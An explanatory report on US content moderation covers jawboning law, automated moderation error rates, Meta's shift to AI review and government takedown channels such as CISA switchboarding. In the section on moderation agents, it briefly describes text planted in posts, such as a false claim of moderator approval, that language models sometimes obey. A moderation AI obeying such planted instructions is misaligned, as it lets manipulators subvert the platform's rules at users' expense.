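# Automated Content Moderation, Government Takedown Requests and Free Speech Rights in the United States

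## Platforms, officials and users: who is bound by what

Content moderation means deciding which posts on a social media platform stay up, which carry a warning label or reach fewer people, and which are removed. In the United States, the companies that run the platforms make these decisions under their own rules and leave much of the work to software. Government officials sometimes ask them to act against a post, an account or a whole subject. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, restrains the officials who ask but not the companies that comply. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from that difference.

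### A hypothetical removal

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Tennessee posts on a large platform during a flood that the federal relief agency has turned families away from a shelter in her town, and she attaches a photograph of a locked door. An agency employee sees the post, believes it is wrong, and worries that it will lead people to stay out in the water. The employee pastes the link into the platform's reporting form for government offices, with a short note saying that the post is false and asking the platform to review it under its misinformation policy. No law requires the platform to act, and the employee does not cite one.

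An AI system processes the form without human review. It checks the post against the company's rules, finds one against harmful misinformation in emergencies that seems to fit, and deletes the post less than a minute after the form came in. The woman receives a notice that her post broke the rule on "harmful misinformation", with a button to appeal. The notice does not mention the agency, so if she appeals, she will argue about the locked door, the only thing in dispute as far as she knows.

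Even someone who could see every step would find it hard to say whether the government silenced her. The employee asked without making a threat. The platform wrote its rule long before the flood, the post may really have broken it, and the software might have found the post on its own an hour later. Without the agency's note, the post might also have stayed up for good. The woman cannot argue any of this because she does not know that the agency wrote to the platform.

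### The official

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", but courts apply it to the whole federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, to states, cities and their officials. For example, a government relief agency would violate the Constitution if it ordered a platform to delete a post about a flood merely because the post embarrassed the agency.

Different rules apply when officials only ask a platform to act. Officials have views about what people publish, and they often have information that a platform lacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026), a statement from a free speech center at Columbia University, says officials may "speak, persuade, inform the public, and enforce the law", but may not use threats or regulatory power to coerce companies into suppressing protected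 speech. Coercion means pressure that a reasonable recipient would take as a threat of government punishment. Courts have tried for decades to define where persuasion ends and coercion begins, and the line is still unclear.

A government request is any communication in which an official asks a platform to remove, restrict or demote content. Some requests are legal orders, which a court or statute requires the platform to obey. Others are informal flags, which have no legal force. In an informal flag, an official asks the platform to review content under the platform's own rules.

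Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to change what speech it carries. The word was earlier used for the Kennedy administration's attempts to make steel companies limit their price increases, as Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told the podcast host Evelyn Douek in *Government Platform Communication, Jawboning, and the First Amendment* (July 2023). Writers differ slightly on what the word covers. *Jawboning against Speech* (Duffield 2022), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes "bullying, threatening, and cajoling", which are its harsher forms. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh (2025) found two meanings in the dictionary definition. An official may persuade, with reasons that carry extra weight because of the office, or may coerce, with an open or implied threat of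 retaliation. The two are hard to separate in practice because the recipient often cannot tell whether a request carries an unspoken threat, so calling something jawboning does not settle whether it was illegal.

### The platform

The First Amendment restricts only state action, meaning conduct that the law attributes to the government, so it generally does not bind platforms, which are private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019, available on FindLaw), the Supreme Court explained that a grocery store with a community bulletin board or a comedy club with an open mic night does not become a state actor by letting strangers speak on its premises. Heavy regulation does not turn a company into a state actor either. Of the few exceptions, the most important for takedowns applies when officials have coerced a private decision, or encouraged it so strongly that the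 law treats it as the government's own.

A platform may forbid speech that no legislature could forbid, and it has speech rights of its own. In *The Future of Government Pressure on Social Media Platforms*, Volokh (2024) reads a 2024 Supreme Court decision on two state laws as protecting a platform's choice of what to include in a curated feed, such as Facebook's news feed. On Volokh's reading, the Court did not resolve whether a state may stop platforms from deleting individual posts or banning users.

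Section 230, a federal law that Congress passed in 1996 and the U.S. Code lists as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, says that an online service is not to be treated as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts. A person defamed by a post therefore generally has to sue whoever wrote it. Another part of the law protects a service from civil liability for voluntarily restricting, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable, even where the Constitution protects that material. The first part also shields removals, because an early and widely adopted court decision read it to bar lawsuits over a service's choice to publish, withdraw or alter content, according to the Congressional Research Service's brief *Section 230*.

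Automated moderation is the use of software to find, rank, label, restrict or remove posts, with or without human review. It comes in several forms:

- Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of a file with a list of banned files, and removes copies automatically.
- A classifier gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule, and the platform acts when the score passes a threshold.
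- A moderation agent, usually built on a language model, reads a report, consults the rules and takes the enforcement step itself. The flood post met one of these.

Human moderators still work alongside the software and are better able to notice the context of a remark. But the Congressional Research Service's *Social Media* (2025) notes that some automated systems remove posts that no moderator will look at unless the user appeals. Software carried out about 72 percent of moderators' content removals on Reddit in the first half of 2024.

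A platform is free to ignore an informal flag but has little reason to. Lakier compares platforms with the steel companies. A steel company that gives in to the White House on prices loses money on every ton, whereas a platform that gives in on one post loses practically nothing, because its advertising revenue depends on a huge number of posts. Advertisers may well dislike the same post that the official does. Volokh adds that a newspaper publisher asked to drop a story is defending its own speech and is often suspicious of the government, but a platform is handling someone else's speech.

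Platforms are also vulnerable to government pressure. In a dissent that Volokh quotes, Justice Samuel Alito listed what a large platform could lose by displeasing the federal government: the protection of Section 230, which Congress could withdraw; freedom from antitrust suits; and diplomatic help against foreign regulators. These risks don't make every request a threat, but they can lead a company to consider the consequences of refusing even when the official says nothing threatening.

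### The user

A user who opens an account enters a contract with the platform by accepting its terms of service, which typically include the content rules and give the company a broad right to remove posts. The *Halleck* opinion mentions that a private forum which breaks a contract or a state law "could perhaps" face liability, but takes no position on whether it would. This offers little help to the woman in Tennessee, because a company does not usually break a contract by doing what the contract allows.

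The user's constitutional rights apply only against the government, so she has a First Amendment claim only if she can show that the agency was involved in the removal of her post. A federal court will then ask whether she has standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. To meet the causation requirement, called traceability, she must link the loss of her post to the agency's conduct rather than to a third party's independent choice. The third party here is the platform, and its notice appears to describe an independent choice.

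### The accountability gap

Under these rules together, a platform can remove a post after a government request without anyone being able, in practice, to hold either the official or the platform accountable. This accountability gap has three parts: the request is hidden, the platform's decision is private, and the official can say that the platform decided for itself.

Requests stay hidden because officials make them by email, by telephone and in private meetings. When a legislature passes a repressive law, people can read it and vote against the legislators who passed it. Jawboning mostly happens "in the shadows", as Lakier told Douek, so voters can't punish it in the same way. Much of what the public knows about contacts between federal officials and platforms came out because a judge let the plaintiffs in one lawsuit collect emails and question officials under oath. Lakier, who said such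 plaintiffs very rarely get that far, was grateful for the disclosure but thought the judge's opinion was poor. Discretion can also have innocent reasons, such as when an agency wants to correct a rumor without advertising it.

The platform's decision is legally a private one, and much of how it is made is also hidden from the public. Companies treat the details of their algorithms as proprietary. Some publish figures on how much they remove and how many users appeal, but as of March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, they were not required to. The woman could not learn why her post was removed even from complete figures.

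The official's answer that the platform decided for itself will often be true. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The majority accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation choices, but found that the platforms "often exercised their own judgment". The platforms had begun to restrict the plaintiffs' posts about COVID-19 before the contacts in question started. But as long as nobody outside the company can see why it acted, the official's answer is just as effective when it is false.

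The parts of this gap depend on one another. If the notice had named the agency, the woman could have complained to it, to her member of Congress or to a newspaper, and the privacy of the platform's reasoning would have mattered less. If the platform had been required to explain its reasons, the flag would probably have come to light. The gap is in what users can find out. It does not imply that the agency or the platform broke any law, and in the flood case quite possibly neither did.

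### Why both parties complain

Whoever holds office can pressure platforms, so each main party has by now seen the other do it. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) describes their ongoing complaints. Republicans often point to conversations that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, held with social media companies about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Democrats object to repeated threats by Brendan Carr, the chair of the Federal Communications Commission, to revoke broadcasters' licenses over what they put on television.

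Under President Biden, White House officials called on platforms in public and in private to do more about vaccine misinformation, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention flagged example posts. These contacts were part of the dispute in *Murthy*. The *Rosado v. Bondi* complaint (2026) alleges that, under President Trump, the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security coerced Facebook into disabling a group about sightings of immigration agents and Apple into removing an app called Eyes Up. The government settled the suit in November, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

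The shared grievance has led to a bipartisan bill, the JAWBONE Act, which Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced in June 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in September by 18 votes to 10, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) reports on a summary of the bill that lists obstacles under existing law. Two of them, the difficulty of proving a violation and the lack of transparency, largely match the accountability gap. Another is the difficulty of getting any recourse after the official has left the job. The flood case has not reached that problem yet, but the employee who sent the flag may have left by the time the woman in Tennessee learns about it, if she ever does.

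## How automated moderation decides, and how often it errs

The AI system that deleted the flood post was one stage of a longer pipeline. A large platform compares uploads with files it has already banned, scores new posts with classifiers, passes some of them to language models given the written rules, and sends some doubtful cases to human reviewers. Each stage produces different kinds of errors. An error here means a decision that the platform's own rules do not support, whether or not the law protects the post.

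### Copies of known files

The fingerprint used in hash matching is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, usually an image or video. In the simplest version, changing one pixel produces a completely different string. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone crops or compresses a picture, and treat a near match as a match.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote in 2026 that companies have long used the technique against child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. It suits abuse images especially well because no context makes them acceptable. Once someone has identified an abuse image, the software can block copies before any user sees them, without further human review.

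A matching system misses any file that nobody has listed yet. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people in an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast it live on Facebook. Millions of users viewed the video while Facebook and YouTube struggled to keep it offline (Bloch-Wehba, 2020, *Automation in Moderation*). A match also doesn't show why someone posted the file. People may post footage of an execution as propaganda or as evidence of a war crime. A 2020 Human Rights Watch report, cited by EFF, warned that nobody could tell how much potential evidence of serious crimes such removals were destroying. If someone lists a legitimate file by mistake, the system removes every copy.

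### Scores and thresholds

Most posts are not copies of known material, so a classifier scores them, usually between 0 and 1, based on the text or image and sometimes on facts about the account. Developers train the classifier on examples that people have labeled. The score measures confidence that a post breaks a rule, not how serious the violation is, so a mild insult can score higher than a veiled death threat if it looks more like the examples labeled as violations.

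The company decides how the score affects the post. Feerst's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* gives the example of a rule against nudity with an exception for breastfeeding. The platform could send every image that the software flags to a human reviewer. It could also block an image automatically, but only when the software assigns more than 95 percent confidence that a nipple is visible and more than 80 percent confidence that no baby is visible.

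Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also removes more innocent posts. Users rarely learn what the threshold is. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, had to infer it by running sentences through commercial systems and seeing which ones were flagged. The threshold was 0.629 for a moderation service from the French company Mistral and about 0.40 for OpenAI's, and neither company had documented much about how it chose its threshold. A platform could lower its threshold and remove far more speech without changing its published rules.

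### Why rare violations produce so many wrong removals

Engineers judge a classifier by several measures, which are easy to confuse:

- Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rule: correct removals divided by all removals.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught: correct removals divided by all violations.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system wrongly removed: wrong removals divided by all acceptable posts.

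Suppose users publish 1 billion posts a day and 0.1 percent of them, or 1 million, break a rule. A classifier removes 95 percent of the violations and wrongly removes 0.5 percent of the acceptable posts. It therefore removes 950,000 posts correctly and 4,995,000 of the 999 million acceptable posts by mistake. Its precision, the share of removed posts that broke a rule, is 950,000 divided by 5,945,000, or about 16 percent, so about five of every six removed posts broke no rule.

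The table shows what happens in this invented example as the false positive rate falls and recall stays at 95 percent.

| False positive rate | Correct removals per day | Wrong removals per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 950,000 | 4,995,000 | 16% |
| 0.05% | 950,000 | 499,500 | 66% |
| 0.005% | 950,000 | 49,950 | 95% |

For 95 percent of its removals to be correct, the classifier can wrongly remove only one in 20,000 acceptable posts. The limit is this strict because the base rate, the share of all posts that break the rules, is so low. For the same reason, a company that advertises its system's overall accuracy discloses very little, since a program that removed nothing would classify about 99.9 percent of the posts in the example correctly.

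Real base rates are roughly this size. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew samples totaling 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022, before Twitter changed hands and became X. The samples covered eight languages and four countries, and three trained native speakers labeled each tweet. On average across the languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful under Twitter's own policy.

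The team then ran widely used classifiers and OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 on the labeled tweets. No threshold gave any classifier both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets, but it also flagged a great many that were not hateful. The classifiers did much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the highest-scoring 3.2 percent, so the scores could help reviewers decide where to look. They would be a very poor basis for automatic removal, because on these averages only about one in 22 tweets in that top 3.2 percent would be hateful.

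The wrongly flagged tweets mostly followed patterns. Among the 0.5 percent with the highest scores, 38 percent were offensive but not hateful, meaning they used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. Others quoted hate speech to discuss it.

Newer models may do better than GPT-5.1, which had only the text of a single tweet and a short definition. A platform can also use the rest of the conversation and the account's history. But the human labelers agreed with one another only moderately, and a better model can't remove that disagreement.

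### Models that read the written rules

To change a rule that a classifier applies, a company has to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. A language model can instead take the post and the rule, written in plain English, and return a label, often with a written reason, so the company can change the rule by editing its text. Google is phasing out its Perspective API, a scoring tool that many platforms used, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes language models as its likely successors.

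Some of these systems report more than others. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and names one of 14 hazard categories. Google's ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text violates whatever policy the user supplies, without giving a reason. No set of written rules anticipates every case, so all of these systems have to decide some cases that their rules don't cover.

Chance and Chang looked for gaps between written policies and automated decisions in the treatment of reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted community now uses among its own members with affection or pride. Llama Guard's written policy defines hateful content as content that demeans or dehumanizes people, so a system that followed it faithfully would leave reclaimed uses alone. The researchers ran 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, through four moderation systems and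 four general-purpose models. Members of the affected communities had labeled the posts as reclaimed or derogatory. No system reliably agreed with these labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Models built for moderation had no clear advantage over general-purpose ones.

The sample is small, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The comparison is also rough in places, because the researchers counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although the model may have flagged the post for something else. Still, the failure appeared in systems from several companies, and earlier research also found that classifiers react more to the presence of a word than to how it is used.

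A second experiment added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. The definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than they changed the decisions. A machine-written explanation may therefore be fluent and cite the correct rule without describing what produced the label.

Guidance for platforms is still in preparation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, announced research in October on how companies can use language models to moderate content while respecting free expression.

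### Agents that carry out the decision

A classifier or a language model labels a post, and a separate program or a person acts on the label. A moderation agent both labels the post and acts on it, which is how the flood post could disappear in less than a minute. The agent can also look up the account's history, choose between deleting a post and limiting its reach, and write the notice to the user.

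The speed leaves no time for anyone to catch a misreading. Agents also work from text written by strangers. A report can misdescribe a post, and a post can contain text addressed to the software, such as a claim that a moderator has already approved it. Language models sometimes follow planted instructions of this kind. Feerst calls moderation a "dynamic and adversarial game", and people who want a rival's post removed have as much reason to manipulate the software as people who want to keep their own posts up.

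An agent may lack the facts. It cannot tell from the flood post and a misinformation rule whether the shelter door in Tennessee was locked. Unless it can find a reliable account of the shelter elsewhere, it has to rely on how plausible the claim looks or on the report's description of it.

There is little public evidence on how often agents err. Chance and Chang measured labels, as did Fasching and Lelkes, but an agent can also label a post correctly and then choose too harsh a penalty. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI*, written for advertisers, warns that AI can make mistakes faster and in greater numbers than people.

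### The human queue

People review content that the software flags but does not decide on, along with user reports and most appeals. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that thousands of contractors around the world do this work for Meta.

Moderators at large platforms handle 600 to 800 items a day, according to research that Tonneau and colleagues cite, or one every 36 to 48 seconds over an eight-hour shift. At 800 items a day, it would take about 7,400 reviewers to look once at every post that the classifier flagged in the invented example. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05 percent would reduce that number to about 1,800, or give the same number of reviewers more time for each post.

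Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue of this kind. Software ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and by how much attention they attracted in their first ten minutes. Human reviewers then started with the highest-ranked tweets, with three people reviewing each one. With as many moderators as X reported in 2023, the queue prevented only 24.5 percent of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. English, French and German users got meaningful protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users got almost none.

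Preventing 80 percent across all eight languages would take about 21,700 full-time positions and cost 7.9 percent of Twitter's annual revenue, or 1.3 percent for English alone. The researchers conclude that hate stays online because of platforms' spending choices rather than technical limits. The simulation lowers the estimate by assuming that reviewers judge correctly and see tweets soon after they are posted, and by counting wages but not offices or managers. Using three reviewers for each tweet raises the estimate. With one reviewer, the cost for all eight languages falls to 2.6 percent of revenue.

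Reviewers also disagree with each other. The labelers in the Twitter study had more training and time than most moderators get, yet their agreement score was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Feerst advises not to "confuse a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem". People can agree on whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin, but if fifty people cannot agree on whether a post is hate speech, automating the decision produces the same contested results faster and in larger numbers.

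### How much is automated now

The largest public count of moderation decisions comes from Europe, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms file a statement of reasons when they restrict content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months in 2026. Platforms described 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated, or about 9 million a day.

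Most of those decisions have little to do with public debate. A few marketplaces dominate the totals, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to the notes to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a reworking of the Commission's data. The 43 percent figure therefore combines decisions about counterfeit shoes with decisions about political posts. It also leaves out cases in which software found the post and a person only confirmed the removal. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of decisions applied the platforms' own terms rather than a law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

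Among the large American companies, Meta has been the most open about replacing reviewers. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and more on AI systems. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described these systems as built on large language models. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised that people would "remain at the center", writing the policies and training and evaluating the systems.

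By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to a company statement relayed by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report, specified that language models had taken over about 50 percent of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. It added that Meta might cut human review of some types of content by more than 90 percent by the end of the year. People usually still handled appeals.

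Several headlines wrongly described the 90 percent as a share of staff. The 50 percent refers to work that used to go to people, so it is in addition to the work that hash matching and classifiers already did without them.

Other platforms have moved in the same direction. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, cut hundreds of jobs in 2024 as it shifted toward AI moderation, according to a Reuters report that Tonneau and colleagues cite. They also note that X reduced its moderation capacity after its 2022 takeover.

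Facebook's older, much-quoted figures are shares of the content it removed, so they don't measure how much it missed or removed by mistake. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told Senate committees that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. In March 2021 he told Congress that AI took down more than 95 percent of the hate speech that Facebook removed. Yet leaked documents indicate that Facebook removed only about 5 percent of all hateful content in 2021, as Tonneau and colleagues point out.

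### What software does better

Cost drives much of the change. Meta could save billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times report. But there are also good reasons to automate besides saving money.

One reason to automate moderation is to protect reviewers' health. EFF, which has criticized automated moderation for years, says the main benefit is that software can spare people from horrific material, which they often review for little pay and with terrible harm to their mental health. Meta gave "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as an example of work better suited to technology, in a statement quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But EFF adds that the people who train the models face similar conditions.

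Speed matters most when each viewing does harm, as with child abuse images or a livestreamed murder. Human reviewers working through a queue are too slow to catch copies of this material as people upload them.

Software can also be more consistent than thousands of human reviewers. With the same settings, a model will usually treat identical posts alike, and engineers who find a repeated error can correct it everywhere at once. Until they find it, the error affects everyone who writes in the same way, whereas a careless reviewer harms only the people whose posts that person reviews.

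### Disagreement, dialect and politics

A system that scores content consistently may still score it differently from other systems. Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million English sentences from templates, combining 125 groups of people with hateful, neutral or positive phrases. They tested seven systems on these sentences, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective API and general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's service.

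Part of that spread may be harmless, because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing on every company's scale. The scores for positive sentences are stronger evidence that a platform changing suppliers would in effect change its rules. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02. For most systems, false alarms on positive sentences without slurs were rare, with average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective API averaged about 0.1. When a positive sentence contained a slur against Black people, Claude scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service scored it between 0.02 and 0.14.

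The systems' scores also differed for sentences with political labels. The average score for hateful sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.42 to 0.94 across systems, and for the same sentences about Christians from 0.59 to 0.97. The sentences were insults assembled from templates, not arguments about policy, so the scores don't measure how any of the systems treats ordinary political speech.

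*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested political slant more directly by giving language models political personas and asking them to identify harmful content. Overall accuracy barely changed. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, averaged 81.3 percent with a persona, compared with 80.8 percent without one. This is only partly reassuring, because two models can each be right about 81 percent of posts but make mistakes on different ones, and a platform's users would notice which posts came down.

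Speakers of some dialects and languages face more errors than others. Fasching and Lelkes cite 2019 research which found that moderation systems may disproportionately penalize African American English. In the Twitter study, Tonneau and colleagues scored the best classifier for each language on how well it ranked hateful tweets above the rest, with 1 being perfect. The scores were 0.31 for French, 0.11 for English, 0.08 for Arabic and 0.02 for Turkish.

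The measure tends to rise when hate is more common. The French sample contained about three times as many hateful tweets as the English one, which partly explains the gap between those two languages. The prevalence of hate can't explain the Turkish result, because the Turkish sample had almost as many hateful tweets as the French one.

Meta's own figures suggest improvement. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* announced the company's first data on the precision of its enforcement worldwide. According to the report, Meta removed less than 1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. A tenth of a percent of that volume is at least 100 million items. In November 2026 the company said that its newer AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations.

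The statement was a reply to Meta employees who had told the Guardian that the systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly removed posts. The employees also said that some teams had shrunk by half and that users found it harder than before to get wrong removals reversed. Harrison Dupré (2026) summarizes both sides in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

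The two accounts are compatible, because an average can improve while results in Swahili or Tamil get worse. Meta reported an average improvement but not the error rate it started from. If human reviewers got 10 of every 100 removals wrong, for example, the new systems would get 8.7 wrong. The employees hear mostly about the cases that went badly and have no way to count the rest.

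## How government requests reach a platform

Platforms usually review posts because software or another user flagged them, but sometimes they do so because a government official objected. The official may present a court order, submit a reporting form, email someone at the company, or only criticize the post in public statements. The channel affects who at the company reviews the post and whether its author learns of the government's objection.

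The table lists the main channels, roughly from the most formal to the least.

| Channel | Typical sender | Form | Who receives it | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Courts, regulators, police | Order or notice citing a law | Legal staff | Often the user; the public sees totals |
| Form or portal | Police, election offices, other agencies | Link with a short explanation | Software, ordinary reviewers or a priority queue | Usually nobody outside |
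| Private email or call | Police, election offices, other agencies | Message to a contact at the company | Specialist teams | Usually nobody, unless a lawsuit or records request exposes it |
| Public demand | Elected officials, heads of agencies | Speech, post or open letter | Executives and policy staff | Everyone sees the demand, but few can trace its effect |
| Pressure on a rule or setting | Any of these | Meeting, letter or threat | Staff who write rules or run ranking systems | The public may see a new rule, but rarely the reason for it |

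### Requests that cite a law

Google's *Government requests to remove content* lists court orders, letters from national and local agencies, and requests from police. Some orders come from users, who forward rulings that certain content is illegal. A request can cite a law without being a legal order, because an agency may only be asserting that a post is illegal.

When a government reports a post as illegal, Meta first checks it against the company's own rules. If the post breaks a rule, Meta removes it everywhere. If it doesn't, Meta may still block it in the country whose law it allegedly violates. Meta's *Case studies* describes an August 2026 request from a Saudi regulator, citing a prosecutor's order, to restrict 183 accounts and pages, including political satire and reporting on regional conflicts. Meta removed 92 under its own rules and blocked the other 91 in Saudi Arabia.

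When Meta blocks content because of a legal request from a government or court, it usually tells the user which authority asked, except in seven places that include India and Brazil. According to the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022), Meta was then still developing such notices for posts it removed under its own rules after a government report. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes more specific notices for formal government reports that content violated local law.

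### Forms and portals

An official without a legal order can use the same report button as anyone else. Meta told the Oversight Board that governments do this, and that the reported posts go to automated review or to ordinary reviewers without the report being marked as official. The company therefore doesn't know that the request came from a government.

Some platforms give agencies a separate form, or give certain organizations "trusted flagger" status and review their reports sooner because they expect them to be reliable. California's election office used a portal of this kind to report the tweet at issue in *O'Handley v. Weber*. The relief agency in the flood case also used a special form, so the platform could have named the agency in its notice.

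For the 2020 election, American officials could also reach platforms through a nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security. Its *Election Security Spotlight* invited election officials to report false posts about voting in their jurisdictions. The center promised to work with the platforms "to get it addressed" and to tell the official about any meaningful developments, but the post's author had no similar way to get updates.

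### CISA as a switchboard

CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, helped develop the nonprofit's reporting route, according to the Center for Internet Security's *After Action Report* (2021). CISA also forwarded complaints itself, a practice called switchboarding. State or local election officials would send CISA posts that looked like disinformation, and CISA would pass them to the platform. Runyan (2025) says in *The Government's Best-Kept Secret* that the practice began in 2018 and intensified during the 2020 election.

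*The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority under Ted Cruz, reproduces an exchange in which a Maryland election official emailed a few tweets about mail-in ballots to Brian Scully, who led the CISA team. Scully forwarded them to Twitter, which immediately replied that it would escalate them. Twitter later confirmed that it had acted on the tweets for violating its policies.

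CISA's messages included disclaimers that the agency would not treat a company better or worse because of what it did with the information. But the agency sometimes followed up. In one exchange Runyan cites, a CISA official wrote to Twitter four days after a report to ask for news. The team did not check whether the speakers were foreign or American.

Nobody has published a total number of government requests. CISA kept a tracker, but the Senate Commerce Committee says the agency never shared it. Two counts give a rough idea of the scale. The Center for Internet Security tracked 209 cases of false or misleading claims about voting in 2020, according to National Memo's *Study*. The Senate committee counts more than 600 "tickets" that the Election Integrity Partnership sent to companies in the two months before the election. The partnership was a coalition of researchers led by Stanford and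 the University of Washington. CISA interns had proposed it, but it was not a government agency. Some of its tickets may concern the same posts as the center's cases.

CISA told CyberScoop that it did not use switchboarding in the 2022 election cycle. *Frustration grows as federal agency struggles to combat election lies* links the change to a lawsuit by Republican attorneys general, while the Senate committee says the agency handed the work to its nonprofit partners. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Marshall (2024), senators acknowledged the department's assurances that switchboarding had ended but asked for written confirmation.

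### One police email and 164 further removals

A British case shows what can happen inside a company after an email like Scully's. In January 2022, an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe", a new track by the rapper Chinx (OS). The track is drill, a type of rap popular among young Black people in London. Drill performers often describe or boast about violence. London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta and asked it to review all content containing the track. They described gang killings in the city and warned that the track could provoke more, but did not claim that it broke the law.

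According to the Oversight Board's decision in the case, Meta's Global Operations team fills in a form about each outside request of this kind, and software calculates a priority score based on factors that include physical danger and legal, reputational and regulatory risk. Meta says the sender's identity does not directly affect the score, although police are well placed to supply facts that do.

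The request then went to the Content Policy team, which decided that the clip contained a "veiled threat". Meta's internal guidance required two signals for that finding, one such as a reference to past violence and the other confirmation from someone with local knowledge that the content could be threatening. The police, who had reported the track, also provided the confirmation. Meta took "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, but experts consulted by the Board translated them as "gun" and "shot".

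Users normally can't appeal decisions by these specialist teams, but this user was able to because of an error. An ordinary reviewer found no violation and restored the clip. Eight days later, Meta removed it again after a second police request. The user received a notice each time, but neither mentioned the police.

Meta staff removed 52 other posts that contained the track. The company also added the clip to a bank of banned media, and its matching system removed another 112 copies over the following months. One of the 52 posts was on Chinx (OS)'s own account, and the resulting penalty took the account over the limit for permanent suspension. An automated process deleted the account six months later, before the Board had decided the case. In November 2022 the Board overturned the removal of the original clip because Meta had too little evidence of a credible threat.

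Meta refused to give the Oversight Board figures on police requests, so the Board asked the police under Britain's freedom of information law. The police first put the total at 286 requests. Their corrected answers, which appear in the Board's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2023), show that they sent social media and streaming companies 992 requests about drill music between June 2021 and May 2022, and that 879 of them, or 89 percent, led to removals. Meta received 28 of the requests and removed content in response to 24. The police reported no requests about any other kind of music. When the Board asked for their policy on flagging lawful content, they replied that they held no information.

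### Public demands and posts about immigration agents

A public demand is visible to everyone, but its effects are hard to trace. In July 2021 President Biden said that platforms were "killing people" by carrying false claims about COVID-19. Such a demand need not name a specific post, so someone whose post about vaccines disappeared a week later would not know whether the president's statement had influenced the platform.

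The Trump administration's demands about immigration enforcement are harder to count. Ars Technica's *Platforms bend over backward to help DHS censor ICE critics, advocates say* (2026) reported in February that officials had spent a year demanding removals from "an unknown number of users and platforms". ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The officials said posts about ICE officers endangered the officers and exposed them to doxing, the publication of someone's private details. Experts said platforms could refuse such demands unless a court ordered them to comply, but early lawsuits showed some had given in. The removals of the Facebook group and the Eyes Up app were part of this campaign.

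Companies have resisted more when officials wanted users identified. Google, Meta and others have refused demands to identify users who criticized the immigration authorities, according to Maariv's *טראמפ לא יאהב את זה*. The Israeli newspaper suggests they refused partly because they fear future investigations by a Congress in which Democrats are stronger.

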